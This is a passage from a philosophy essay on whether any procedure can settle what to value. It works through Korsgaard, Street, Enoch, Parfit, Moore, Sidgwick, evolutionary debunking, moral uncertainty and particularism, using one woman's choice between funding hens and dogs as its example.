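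Step 5 seems to assume that whatever gives things their value must have value itself, which isn't true in general. Fans can make someone a celebrity by paying attention to her without being celebrities themselves. A severely depressed father might think his own life worthless and still get up every morning for his daughter.

Korsgaard's later formulation, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, avoids part of this objection. We *express* the value we place on ourselves, she now argues, when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so worth pursuing. Valuing herself is then part of how a person pursues things, and she need not infer her own value from the value of what she pursues. This fits someone who expects the world to make room for her career, but it fits the father less well, because he thinks his daughter's happiness is worth pursuing because of *her*.

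Sharon Street, the leading Humean constructivist, argued that the mistake lies in the question that leads to step 5. Korsgaard has the reader ask whether it really matters what animals like us do, and says that we must answer yes. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Street replied that nobody can ask this without relying on some values. If Mara sets aside all her values before asking, she has no basis for an answer, and if she keeps some, her answer depends on which ones. She might decide that human life matters because it includes friendship and dogs, rather than that friendship and dogs matter because human life does.

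Korsgaard grants that consistency alone doesn't establish step 6. I can admit that your humanity gives *you* reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, without sharing yours. Two egoists could agree on this and still fight. She instead adapts Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could ever understand. If a word stands for whatever sensation makes me want to say it, I cannot misuse it, and a word that I cannot misuse means nothing. Korsgaard argues that reasons similarly involve someone who lays down a law and someone who can break it, and that if I can bind myself in this way, others must be able to bind me too.

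She supports this with two examples. If I call your name in the street, you have to either stop or ignore me, and if you walk on, you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. If you are tormenting a stranger who says "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", you realize that you would resent it and would think your tormentor obliged to stop. You can avoid this thought only by hearing the stranger's words as noise, which nobody can do with a language they know.

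The scenes are realistic, but the comparison with language shows only that other people can understand my reasons. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to help him. Korsgaard anticipates an egoist who objects that she has only described how susceptible people are to pressure, and she answers that the tormentor has already recognized the stranger as a person like himself. But the tormentor may recognize this and still deny that the stranger's pain gives him a reason to stop. Step 6 looks like the weaker of the two disputed steps, and without it step 5 would give each of us only a reason to value ourselves.

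### Values without a guarantee

Street kept the idea that valuing brings commitments with it, but dropped the claim that there are values everyone must share. According to "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), a person has a reason if her judgment that she has it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. The facts matter to this scrutiny, and its standards come from what valuing involves. The traveller who was "determined" to catch her train but saw no reason to leave failed to do something that anyone who has an end must do, rather than violating a cosmic rule. Everything else depends on the values a person happens to start with, which is why Street calls the view Humean.

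Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defines constructivism by the practical standpoint, which is the standpoint of someone who values things. She argues that the usual definition, by procedures such as Kant's test, is a mistake. On her definition, a claim about reasons is true if it follows from that standpoint, much as a theorem follows from axioms. A procedure is at most a way to work out what follows, so Mara could complete every step of some recommended reflection and still miss something that her values imply. She can be right or wrong about what follows, though what follows depends on her own attitudes.

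This comparison makes the view sound more exact than it is, because axioms are sentences, while Mara's standpoint includes affections and half-formed commitments. In *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to explain what words like "ought" mean. They think the status of constructivism has remained unclear partly because its defenders have given no clear account of this. Conflicting values, like those of Greif's smoker, also make the view less exact.

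The best-known objection to Street's view concerns a person whose values have no such gaps. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer. He has his facts right, chooses effective means, and holds no value that conflicts with his aim. Street's view implies that he has most reason to torture people, which many philosophers consider enough to refute it.

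Street accepts the verdict in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) and tries to make it less shocking. She separates moral reasons from what a person has most reason to do overall. We can still call Caligula cruel and his acts wrong while admitting that he has no reason of his own to stop, and our own values give us excellent reasons to stop him. The ideally coherent Caligula is also far stranger than a one-line description suggests. The historical emperor presumably wanted admiration and feared assassins, and a person with such ordinary concerns might well reason his way to some restraint. The coherent Caligula must lack all such concerns, or have them arranged so that they never count against torture, so our intuitions about human tyrants may not be much of a guide to him.

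These replies make the verdict easier to accept, but it still follows that if Mara had started with Caligula's values, she would now have his reasons and would be making no mistake. Street accepts this contingency, partly because she argues separately that evolution poses a problem for realism. Someone who finds that contingency intolerable has to show that Caligula is mistaken, either about an independent fact or about what his own agency commits him to.

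### Why be an agent?

*Constitutivism* is the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to act. Korsgaard's argument is constitutivist, and in later work she says that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent. David Velleman thinks that action aims at making sense of oneself. If either aim required decency, Caligula would be failing at something he must attempt whenever he acts.

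Enoch attacked all such theories in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). The rules of chess determine how I may move a bishop if I am playing, but they give me no reason to play. Enoch imagined a *shmagent*, who is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim the theory says that action must have. If we tell him that he is therefore not really acting, he answers that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". To persuade him, we would need to show him a reason to be an agent, and that reason could not come from the rules of agency. Enoch concluded that those rules can't be the source of all reasons.

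Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the largest jurisdiction, since playing chess and deciding to stop are both ways of being an agent. It is also *closed*, because we cannot step outside it to decide whether to take part. I can stop playing chess and ask whether it is worth my time, but if I ask the same about agency, I am still looking for reasons and weighing them, which is what agents do. Even someone deciding whether to kill himself is looking for a good enough reason, and would have to take effective means if he found one. A shmagent can therefore object only by arguing with us, which makes him an agent.

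Velleman had similarly replied that requests for reasons make sense only within agency. In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Paul Katsafanas argued that aims set standards of success. If I aim at something, I succeed to the extent that I achieve it. An aim present in every action therefore sets a standard for every action. Although a chess player can escape the standards of chess by resigning, nobody can escape this standard by changing their plans.

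In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), Enoch replied that an agent, and not only an outsider, can ask why an aim she is stuck with should have any authority over her, and that being stuck with it does not answer the question. A prisoner whose guards forced him to play chess every day could not escape the game, but he might move the pieces without caring whether he won, and this need not be a mistake. Ferrero concedes that although agency is closed, agents who reflect on it may not find it justified.

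The constitutivist can reply that the prisoner at least has to move the pieces, whereas someone who wholly abandoned the aim of action would not be acting. But if merely acting satisfies the aim, Caligula satisfies it too. If people can satisfy it to different degrees, he can ask why he should do more than the minimum.

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) thinks that philosophers have greatly overestimated Enoch's objection because both sides misunderstand where agency's norm gets its authority. One way to resist Enoch without relying on inescapability is to deny that agents need a reason to be agents. A man may have had no good reason to become a father and still have a father's reasons to feed his child, so Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent can be misplaced. But we accept the father's reasons because we already think that children matter, and constitutivists cannot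 assume such a value when explaining where all values come from.

The dispute over inescapability may also matter less than it seems to. Ferrero leaves aside whether any substantive norms follow from the nature of agency. Nobody can avoid responding to reasons to some extent and making some effort to take the means to their ends, and an ideally coherent Caligula does both well. He would fail by the standard of richer aims, such as valuing humanity, but it is much less obvious that every agent has those aims.

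### Mara's commitments

The universal law test permits Mara to fund either charity, since people could still support the animals they love, or give where the suffering is worst, if everyone did the same. Korsgaard thinks that pain is an animal's perception that it has a reason to change its condition, that we must value our own animal nature if we are to value anything, and that an animal's cries can therefore oblige us as a person's words do. If she is right, Mara cannot treat the hens as irrelevant. But Korsgaard leaves open which obligations we have and how to settle conflicts between them, so Mara still does not know where to send the money. On Street's view, the answer depends on what else Mara values. If she opposes suffering in any animal, holds this value more firmly than her affection for dogs, and on reflection sees that affection as a distraction, she has most reason to move the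 money. If loyalty to dogs matters to her just as much and for its own sake, her values may not settle the question.

Of the four tests for a procedure, Street's view does best on whether the result can matter to Mara, because the result follows from things she already cares about. We can also state the view without naming any particular value, until her values conflict and we need a rule for choosing between them. It may then give no definite result. When it does give one, she has a reason to accept it, since rejecting it would conflict with her other values, but the view gives her no reason to keep those values.

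The Kantian version is meant to give Mara a reason that she could not disown, whatever she cared about. Korsgaard would have provided one if steps 5 and 6 were sound, and it would matter to Mara at least in the sense that she was already committed to it. As things stand, the argument does not establish that commitment. The universal law test gives definite verdicts on some policies, such as the borrower's, but leaves many others open. Its steps do not mention dogs, hens or suffering, but to write the maxim for the first step, Mara has to decide whether it is relevant that these animals are dogs.

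## Values as facts independent of what anyone wants

Realists think the ideally coherent Caligula is wrong about whether suffering is worth causing, much as someone can be wrong about the age of the earth. Street (2006), who rejects realism, stresses in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that according to realists, some evaluative truths don't depend even on the attitudes people would have after reflection. She therefore classes Railton's theory as antirealist, because it makes what is good for Lonnie depend on what his informed self would want for him.

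### Agony on a Tuesday

In an interview, Parfit (1995) described an imaginary man who gives every part of his future the same weight, except that he is indifferent to anything he will go through on a coming Tuesday. He would choose great agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday, although he knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will be the one to feel it. Parfit thought that the man has a reason to prefer the mild pain, because the agony will be so much worse, and that the day of the week gives him no reason to prefer the agony. Parfit compared him to ordinary people who put off an ordeal even though the delay will make it worse.

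This man is hard to fault using only his present attitudes, since he chooses effective means and his preferences could be perfectly consistent. Parfit used similar cases to build a short argument, which T. R. Edward takes from *On What Matters* (2011). Someone who does not care about future agony still has a reason to avoid it. If people had reason only to satisfy their present desires, that person would have no such reason. So not all reasons come from present desires.

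A subjectivist can answer that the man will desperately want the pain to stop once Tuesday arrives, and that future desires count too. This gives the right verdict while still tying his reason to one of his own attitudes, so the case does not establish realism by itself. But the man could ask why a desire he doesn't have yet, and doesn't care about, should matter to him today. In her 2009 paper on the subject, Street instead defended the man's indifference, on the condition that he really is coherent.

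Parfit (2001) holds that facts provide our reasons, and the relevant fact here is what agony is like. If agony is worth avoiding whatever anyone wants, no procedure could change that, and one that led the man to choose agony on Tuesday would be wrong. A realist can therefore accept a procedure that tracks what is valuable, but not one that constitutes it.

Realists disagree about what these facts are. Jurjako reports in *Replies to My Critics* that Enoch can be read as holding that normative properties exist in a weighty, metaphysical sense, while Parfit thought only that some normative claims are true. T. M. Scanlon holds that each subject matter has its own standards of truth, so claims about reasons, like claims about numbers, don't need to match anything in the physical world to be true.

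Enoch also argues that such truths exist. We believe in electrons because we cannot explain our observations without them. Enoch thinks we also cannot deliberate without normative truths, since someone deciding what to do is trying to find the right answer, not just pick one. According to Worsnip, Enoch challenges opponents to say why needing something for explanation justifies believing in it when needing it for deliberation does not. One difference is that electrons have to exist for the explanation to be correct, whereas Mara could deliberate just as well without a right answer, as long as she believed there was one.

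### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore gave an argument that, if it works, rules out every constitutive procedure. He aimed it at the views that to be good is to be pleasant, or to be something we desire to desire. We can put the argument in four steps, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

1. Someone who understands the words "pleasant" and "good" can agree that a thing is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good.
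2. She could not sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is pleasant.
3. So to think that something is good is not the same as to think that it is pleasant.
4. So goodness and pleasantness are different properties.

We can replace "pleasant" with the result of any procedure. Suppose Mara spends her month on the poultry farm, and her fully informed self wants her to put hens first. She can still ask, without misunderstanding any word, whether she *ought* to put hens first. She can ask the same question about whatever survives reflective equilibrium, and about whatever follows from her other values. Moore allowed that everything pleasant might turn out to be good. Similarly, a procedure might happen to return all and only the things worth valuing, but on his view it would identify them without making them valuable.

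Most defenders of natural definitions attack the fourth step. Someone can understand the words "water" and "H2O" and still sensibly wonder whether water is H2O, even though they are the same substance. Likewise, being good and being what an informed self would want may be one property under two descriptions. This reply succeeds, so Moore did not refute constitutive procedures.

He did make it hard to establish such an identity by definition alone, so its defenders have to discover it some other way. Chemists could do this for water because people already agreed on which samples were water and could take them to a laboratory, but people don't agree on samples of goodness. Street describes how the philosophers Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink propose to find which natural facts are evaluative. They would start from existing evaluative judgments, give extra weight to those that seem correct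 if any judgment is, such as that Hitler was morally depraved, and then work towards making the judgments coherent with one another and with science. This is reflective equilibrium again, and it may be a good way to proceed, but it uses a person's values to decide which procedure gives the right values.

Moore's critics also need to explain why the question stays open however many facts we supply. Non-cognitivists think that calling something good is taking a stand on it, not describing it, and they answer that no description can commit us to a stand. Their answer is a problem for realists too. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even knowing independent truths about what we ought to do would not settle what to do. Mara could learn for certain that she ought to fund the hens and still wonder whether to do it.

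A realist will probably say that Mara already has her reason and is failing to respond to it. But a defender of informed desire could say the same when Mara asks whether she should value what her informed self wants her to value. If the realist may dismiss an open question in this way, Moore's question also loses some force.

### Sidgwick's four conditions

Nobody can see or touch the badness of agony, so realists need to explain how people find out about it. Many point to mathematics, where we seem to grasp a few truths directly and then argue from those. But a prejudice can also feel like such a truth. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick proposed four conditions that an apparently self-evident principle should meet before we rely on it.

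1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other principles we accept as self-evident.
4. Other people whose judgment we have no more reason to doubt than our own do not deny it.

Sidgwick thought that ethics especially needs the second condition, because people tend to mistake any strong feeling for an intuition. They make the same mistake with custom. A gentleman of Sidgwick's day could see what was honourable or polite as quickly as he could see what was right, and felt no need for a further reason. He had to reflect before he noticed that the authority of etiquette came only from the habits of polite society. Sidgwick defended the fourth condition by arguing that truth is the same for all minds. If you deny what I affirm, at least one of us is wrong, and if I have no more reason to suspect you of error than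 myself, I should move towards neutrality.

Mara might propose that we ought to keep faith with animals that depend on us. Nearly everyone would agree until someone asked what "depend" means. If it means that an animal would die without human care, the principle covers every farmed hen, and many people will reject it. If it means that an animal has learned to trust a particular person, the principle leaves out many of the dogs at the shelter. Sidgwick found the same pattern throughout common-sense morality, with people generally agreeing on vague maxims but disagreeing once someone made them precise.

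Sidgwick thought a few very abstract principles did better. One is that a person should care equally about every part of her future, except where some parts are less certain than others. By this principle, the man who ignores Tuesdays is making a mistake. Another is that the good of one individual matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other. If that principle covers animals, it counts in the hens' favour. But Sidgwick also found it reasonable for a person to put her own happiness first. He could not reconcile this with impartial benevolence by the end of the book, which meant, by his own third condition, that something was wrong.

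In *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879), Sidgwick argued that even a self-evident principle, which needs no support from other truths, may be unfamiliar to a particular person, who must reach it from things she already believes. For example, Mara is sure that it is bad for a dog to suffer. If asked why, she may say that it hurts, and then notice that this reason isn't specific to dogs. The argument leads her to a wider principle, but if Sidgwick is right, she can then see that the principle is true without relying on her belief about dogs.

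This looks a lot like adjusting principles to judgments, and philosophers still dispute which method Sidgwick was using. Skelton (2010) explains in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* that Rawls read him as seeking the best overall fit with common-sense morality, while Singer reads him as building on self-evident foundations.

On either reading, the four conditions are checks rather than a procedure. Mara can use them to reject candidate principles but not to produce them, and if two principles seem self-evident but conflict, she learns that something is wrong but not what. Sidgwick did not think that a principle that passes all four must be true. Applying the fourth check may also require value judgments. To decide whether a factory farmer who denies her principle is as reliable as she is, Mara may have to judge whether someone who cares so little about hens can have good judgment. This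 problem would arise less often if careful thinkers came to agree, as Parfit predicted.

### Why we value what we do

A tracking procedure is only useful to someone who has grounds to think that it tracks. Street argues that if realism were true, nobody would have such grounds. She starts from the evolutionary point that creatures inclined to protect themselves, feed their young and return favours left many more descendants than creatures that saw a threat to their lives as a reason to run towards it, or kinship as a reason to attack. Since people don't seem to inherit moral opinions in their genes, natural selection probably shaped our considered opinions indirectly, through more basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel called upon to kill another male's offspring,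 and females might not hold it against them.

Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on them. If they are roughly right, realists have to say whether the pressures that shaped our values were related to the independent truths about value.

If the evolutionary forces that shaped our values had nothing to do with independent evaluative truths, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might land there, but only by luck. A realist can reply that we can also use reason to correct our course. Street answers that we can only test one evaluative judgment by relying on others, so if all of them are distorted, the ones we use for the test are distorted too. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also denies that moral reflection operates independently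 of evolution. This counts especially against Sidgwick's second condition, because a bias that the whole species inherited could survive any amount of careful reflection. It would also pass the fourth condition.

The other possibility is that there is a connection, and our ancestors survived because they could perceive what was truly worth doing. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better, namely that valuing certain things helped our ancestors because it made them act in useful ways. Parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore had more surviving children. This explanation works whether or not the thought was true. It also covers attitudes many of us now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist would hardly want to say we have this tendency because our ancestors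 perceived that outsiders matter less.

According to Street, antirealists avoid the problem. On their view, evolution gave us our first values and truths about value depend on what we value, so it is no surprise that our values and those truths fit together.

Street applies similar reasoning to pain, which realists often treat as their best case. Suppose a patient with a broken leg takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation from it. It seems wrong to insist that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to stop it. If we answer that it no longer counts as pain, because pain is by definition something a creature is inclined to avoid, we admit that pain's badness depends partly on an attitude. This is a good argument against the view that a sensation could be bad for someone who did not mind it at all, but Parfit's example does not require that view. The man who ignores future Tuesdays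 will hate the agony while he is in it, and Parfit claims that on Monday he already has a reason to avoid it, whatever he thinks about it that day. A realist can accept that badness depends on how an experience feels to someone and still deny that it depends on anyone's judgments about what matters.

### Survival as a common cause

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists have to explain why our normative beliefs match the normative truths, given that neither produces the other. Two things can match because a third explains both, as two clocks agree if one person set them. Enoch's third factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Evolution favors creatures that value what helps them survive, so they tend to value things that are in fact good, even though goodness itself never influenced their values.

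Erik Wielenberg uses our mental faculties as the third factor. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* explains that he starts from the widely accepted idea that if rights exist, any creature with certain faculties, such as reason, has them. The same faculties enable a creature to believe that it has rights, so a creature able to form this belief will be correct, even if evolution produced the faculties for different purposes.

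Both explanations begin with a claim about value, and a critic can object that evolution would have given us these beliefs about survival and rights whether or not they were true. Realists answer that everyone has to argue this way. For example, biologists who explain why our eyes are reliable learned their biology by using their eyes. Dogramaci (2022) argues that evolution can explain the reliability of our moral beliefs just as well as that of our perceptions, and that the difference between them is an illusion.

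Realists also accuse their critics of the same fault. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* argues that any attempt to undermine realism by appealing to evolution has to assume its conclusion at some point. In *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katzke (2024) attributes to Katia Vavova the objection that such reasoning works only if it undermines all our beliefs, not just the evaluative ones, but thinks Street can answer it.

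The charge of circularity does seem to leave a real difficulty, because a lion philosopher could give an argument of the same form as Enoch's. It could assume that spreading one's own line is good, point out that evolution made lions value this, and conclude that lions' values are roughly correct, including their readiness to kill cubs. We would think that conclusion false. Creatures with false values might also flourish for a million years without noticing anything wrong, whereas bad eyesight tends to make creatures walk into things.

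So the third-factor replies show that a realist can believe without contradiction that her values are roughly correct, but they give her no new reason to believe it. They also don't help Mara much, because she can't work out from the value of survival or the existence of rights how much more to care about a dog than a hen.

### Acting on two theories at once

A realist who thinks there is a correct answer may still be unsure what it is, and Mara has to send the money somewhere. MacAskill (2014) gives an easy case in *Normative Uncertainty*. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a risotto she would enjoy just as much. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter, but it might. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so she should order it.

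For cases where theories favour different options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend treating doubt about values much like doubt about the weather. The *choiceworthiness* of an option, on a given theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct. A person's *credence* in a theory is how likely she thinks it is, from 0 to 1. For each option A, we multiply the two for every theory and add up the results:

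EC(A) = Σ P(Tⱼ) × CWⱼ(A)

Here P(Tⱼ) is her credence in theory j, and CWⱼ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. The total is A's *expected choiceworthiness*, and she should choose the option for which it is highest.

MacAskill's thesis has an example in which the best choice does not rank first on any single theory. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug, a human patient and two sick chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare counts as much as humans' and that it counts for nothing. Curing the man completely is worth 100 on either theory. Curing both chimpanzees is worth 200 if they count and 0 if they don't. If she splits the dose, the man recovers almost completely and the chimpanzees recover halfway, which is worth 199 if they count and 99 if they don't. The expected value is 100 for curing the man, 100 for curing the chimpanzees and 149 for splitting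 the dose, so she should split it.

Suppose Mara is unsure between two theories. On the impartial theory, she should prevent as much suffering as she can. On the loyalty theory, she owes the most to dogs, though she owes hens something too. She finds the loyalty theory a little more likely. The last two columns of the table show the results after we multiply every number in the loyalty theory by three.

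| | Impartial (credence 0.4) | Loyalty (credence 0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness | Loyalty, times three | New expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the hens | 100 | 20 | 40 + 12 = 52 | 60 | 40 + 36 = 76 |
| Fund the dogs | 10 | 60 | 4 + 36 = 40 | 180 | 4 + 108 = 112 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should fund the hens under the first set of numbers and the dogs under the second, though both sets represent the same loyalty theory. In each, the step from funding hens to funding dogs is twice as large as the step from keeping the money to funding hens. MacAskill and colleagues call this kind of measurement an interval scale. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, we can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant, or add a constant to them, without changing the theory they represent. Adding a constant changes every option's value equally, so it never affects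 the choice. Multiplying can reverse the choice, and here it does once the multiplier passes 1.5.

Mara might also doubt this way of handling doubt. Even if she accepts it, she still has to know how a unit of prevented suffering compares with a unit of loyalty, and neither theory contains that information. The comparison matters even more when an unlikely theory has very high stakes. If she gives a credence of 0.001 to a theory on which funding the hens is better by a million units, that theory adds 1,000 units to the case for the hens and outweighs everything in the table.

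Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes taking the numbers from the person instead of the theories. Mara would ask how much she would desire to fund the hens, supposing the impartial theory were true, and how much she would desire to fund the dogs, supposing the loyalty theory were true. She would then multiply the strengths of these desires by her credences, as before. The numbers share a unit because they all measure the strength of one person's desires. The method also works for moral views that come without numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, and a theory cannot dominate her choice just by assigning enormous values.

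Makins argues that we can compare a desire under one supposition with a desire under another, since people do this easily, for example when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny and not if it rains. He is replying to Richard Bradley, who thinks such comparisons make no sense because a supposition is a standpoint from which we compare options. Makins's reply seems right, but his proposal has a worse problem for a realist. Suppose the man who ignores future Tuesdays comes to think that agony on a Tuesday probably matters as much as agony on any other day. He asks how much he would want to avoid it if that were true, and finds that he still would not care. By this method, he should choose the agony. Makins can accept this result because his theory is about how to pursue one's ends and does not require anyone to care about morality, but a realist has to reject it, because realism implies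 that the man has a reason to avoid the agony whatever he wants.

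## Judgment without rules

Sidgwick's gentleman could see at once what was polite, and Sidgwick concluded that we should check such quick perceptions against clear principles. Aristotle thought we often have to check the principles against our perceptions instead. He wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that general statements about how to live are true only for the most part, and that judging a particular case depends on perception. When a law gives the wrong result in an unusual case, he wanted a ruling that fits the case, and he compared such a ruling to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. He called the ability to judge well about how to live *practical wisdom*, and thought people acquire it through upbringing and long experience.

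If he was right, Mara could come to know what to value even if nobody could write down how she did it. So the lack of a procedure would not mean her question has no answer.

### Adding two

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) develops Aristotle's view with the example of kindness. A kind person notices when a situation calls for kindness, and she needs no other reason to act. This takes more than concern for people's feelings. If sparing Ann's feelings would mean denying Ben something he has a right to, a genuinely kind person can tell that Ben's right is what matters. So she cannot be fully kind without also being fair, and by the same argument she needs every other virtue too. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single ability to see what a situation requires.

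McDowell thinks that nobody could write down a set of principles that, together with the facts, would yield every verdict a thoughtful adult reaches. Philosophers call this the *uncodifiability* thesis. However carefully she drew up her code, she would meet cases where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. This need not mean that she had changed her mind, because the code might never have captured her view.

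But without a rule, what makes her verdicts consistent rather than a series of whims? McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out, since it all fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that". Asking him beforehand would not have helped, because he would have said that he was adding 2.

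When a pupil who understands the instruction "add 2" reaches 1000, we expect him to write 1002 next. McDowell thinks we are right to expect this, because people with a common nature and similar training share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. We like to think that a mental mechanism keeps producing the right numbers, but our only evidence for it is the finite stretch of behaviour we have seen, so it gives us no extra reason to expect 1002. A further rule could not replace the shared sense, since the pupil would have to apply that rule as well.

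Following a rule in arithmetic therefore depends on shared responses. If that does not make arithmetic irrational, a kind person is not irrational for depending on them too. This answers the charge that her judgments are whims, but it does not show that her outlook is uncodifiable, since the pupil's series also depends on shared responses and has a formula. McDowell bases the claim of uncodifiability on Aristotle and on the common experience that moral codes go wrong in cases their authors did not foresee, but a critic can always hope for a better code that handles those cases.

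People also share fewer responses in ethics than in arithmetic. McDowell grants that ethics, unlike mathematics, has hard cases in which someone runs out of arguments and can only say "Don't you see?" If Mara says that a hen in a cage is like a dog in a cage, and her friend denies it, each may think the other is missing something. McDowell points out that they can keep arguing, for example by describing the hen's life more skilfully or by asking what the concept of cruelty is for. He counts this as reasoning, even though it falls short of proof. It may still change neither of their minds.

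### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy argues for *particularism*, the view that moral thinking does not depend on principles. It rests on the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing, or against the act, in another. In *Moral Particularism*, an article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy first shows this for beliefs. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But if I think I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. It is no longer a reason to believe that it is red, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh.

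Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, which usually counts in favour of doing it, but not when that person is a torturer at work.

A defender of principles can reply that we have described the reasons too briefly. Perhaps the whole reason is "I promised freely, and what I promised is not immoral". Dancy answers by distinguishing a reason from an *enabling condition*. My promise is a reason to keep my word. The fact that nobody forced me to make it is not itself a reason, but if someone had forced me, my promise would give me no reason to keep it. If we pack every such condition into the principle, Dancy says, we get a long statement which guarantees that some part of it is a reason.

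Another argument for fixed reasons is that we can find out what a feature contributes by imagining it as the only relevant one. Dancy objects that this is like trying to work out what a footballer did for his team by imagining him alone on the field.

The distinction between reasons and enabling conditions seems right, but it does little to undermine the idea of a procedure, because a procedure can include both. For example, it could count a promise in favour of an act unless someone forced us to make it or the act is immoral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that critics have made this point with Kant, who arguably thought that a person's happiness counts only when its pursuit is consistent with the moral law. A principle then determines how the relevance of happiness varies from case to case.

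To rule out a procedure, particularists would have to show that nobody could finish the list of conditions, or that no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict. Selim Berker objects that without such a formula it is unclear what "counting in favour" means. That seems too strict, because we understand well enough how a pause contributes to a joke without having a formula for what is funny.

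Particularists also need to explain what experience teaches if it doesn't teach principles. Dancy compares learning from experience to learning the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four" and also "the smoke rose higher and higher", without treating one as standard and the other as a departure. She knows a range of uses for the word. Similarly, if an animal's trust once mattered to what Mara should do, she has learned to check whether it matters this time, but she can't infer that it must.

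### Making an end more definite

Even if no principle determines what Mara should value, she can think about it. Aurel Kolnai, in "Deliberation is of Ends" (1962), and David Wiggins, in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975–76), argued that people deliberate about ends as well as means, because many of their ends are too vague to act on. Someone who wants an interesting holiday, to use one of Wiggins's examples, needs to work out what would count as one before it makes sense to look up trains. She might consider walking in the Alps, find that she is really looking forward to the villages, and revise her idea of what she wanted.

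Henry Richardson (1994) developed the idea of *specification* into a theory of how people can reason about final values, including ones that conflict. A person specifies an end by adding relevant detail, such as when, how or for whom to pursue it. Achieving the more detailed end must still be a way of achieving the original. Two vague ends that conflict may turn out to be compatible once they are specified.

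Mara's "less suffering" could mean reducing suffering as much as her money can, which favours the hens. It could also mean that animals in her care should not suffer, which favours the shelter's dogs if she regards them as partly hers. To find out which is closer to what she cares about, she might recall when she first started saying it. Suppose it was after she found a fox in a trap. The fox was never in her care, so the narrower reading leaves out something that moved her from the beginning. She can therefore reject that reading for a reason she did not get from a principle.

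She can specify her loyalty to dogs as well. Perhaps she could not bear to abandon the dogs that the shelter took in because it was expecting her money. In that case, she can keep paying until those dogs have homes and then give the money to help the hens. This would satisfy both ends, and she would probably not have thought of it by asking which she ranks higher.

Unfortunately, Mara could also remove the conflict by narrowing "less suffering" until it no longer covered hens. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson looks to Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom for a way to avoid specifying ends arbitrarily. If we instead judge specifications only by how well they make her ends fit together, several may do equally well, as several equilibria did. Memories like that of the fox help, but once they run out, it is hard to tell whether she is still discovering what her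 end was or has begun to make it up.

Iris Murdoch described a change in a person's outlook that involves no choice between options. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), a mother-in-law thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife noisy and childish but always behaves perfectly towards her. Murdoch supposes the young woman has since emigrated or died, so the older woman's conduct towards her cannot change. The mother-in-law suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see the noise as high spirits and the childishness as youth. Murdoch calls this effort *attention*, by which she means looking justly and lovingly at a particular person.

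The mother-in-law had no rule for choosing her words, since the same laugh can strike one listener as noisy and another as cheerful. Murdoch allowed that some people would say the mother-in-law was deceiving herself. Her change of view looks like progress mainly because she was correcting for faults she had good reason to suspect in herself. McDowell, acknowledging Murdoch, similarly concludes that people who rely on perception instead of rules should be humble about their verdicts, because selfish fantasy distorts what people see.

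Mara could notice that she has only ever thought of hens as food, and look at them again in the same spirit. But the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example had one person to see justly, whereas Mara has to divide her money. Close attention to any animal, dog or hen, would probably make its claims seem larger. Mara could become convinced that she had been unfair to hens and still not know how much to give them.

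### The argument from learning

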